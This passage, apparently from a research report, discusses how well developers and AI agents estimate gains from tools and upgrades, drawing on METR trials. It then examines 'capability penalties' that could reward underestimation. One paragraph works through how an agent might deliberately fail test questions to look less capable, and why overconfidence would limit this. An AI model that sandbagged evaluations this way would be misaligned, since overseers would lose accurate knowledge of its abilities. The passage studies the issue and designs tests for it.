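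The developers' error matters more for a capability penalty than overconfidence about a single task does, because they got the direction of the change wrong. A penalty based on their believed gain would have applied even though they had become slower. Experience did little to correct the belief. One likely reason is that a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. An agent that judges an upgrade after using it lacks the same comparison unless someone tests a copy without the upgrade.

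The trial used tools from early 2025, and its speed result no longer describes current tools. METR began a second round later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no change. METR considered these estimates of time saved unreliable and probably too low, because many developers had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. As a tool becomes more useful, people become less willing to work without it, which makes the baseline harder to measure.

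People are not necessarily worse than models at judging themselves. In a comparison by Trent Cash and others, cited by Barkan and colleagues, language models were usually about as good as people, or better, at telling which answers would be right on trivia and hand-drawn pictures. The developers' task was harder because they had to estimate a difference between two ways of working.

### Tests that attach a cost to the estimate

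None of these experiments penalized a model based on its own estimate of its gain. The contracts came closest, but the model lost money when it failed at a task it had accepted, so it did best by estimating accurately rather than overconfidently. A capability penalty would reward a low estimate even when it is wrong. The experiments therefore measure how large the errors are when nobody has a reason to underestimate, but not how much a penalty would increase them.

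The usual overconfidence could limit one form of cheating. An agent might deliberately fail some questions on an outside test to look less capable, but to reach a particular score it must know which questions it can answer. Suppose it can answer 60 out of 100 but believes it can answer 90, including those 60. If it aims for a score of 50 by trying 50 of the 90 at random and deliberately failing the rest, it will get only about 33 right. Barkan and colleagues expect that errors of this size would probably be noticeable in current models. This protection would weaken as models became better at judging themselves, and it doesn't work against an agent that would accept any low score.

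Researchers could test the effect of a capability penalty directly with existing methods. They could take an upgrade with a measurable effect, such as a new tool or more time to think, and ask copies of an agent to forecast its benefit. Some copies would lose points in proportion to the benefit they forecast. The other copies would have no penalty, so their errors would serve as the baseline, and the difference between the groups would show the penalty's effect. To see whether training makes the effect stronger, the researchers would also have to train some copies on the penalised score.

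Researchers would also need to measure the real gain carefully. If an agent succeeds about half the time and researchers run 100 tasks with the upgrade and a different 100 without it, the 95% margin of error on the gain is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 tasks in each set, it is about 4 points. Using the same tasks for both usually reduces the margin, but a test with 100 tasks could still miss a gain that matters. It also wouldn't measure abilities that the chosen tasks don't use.
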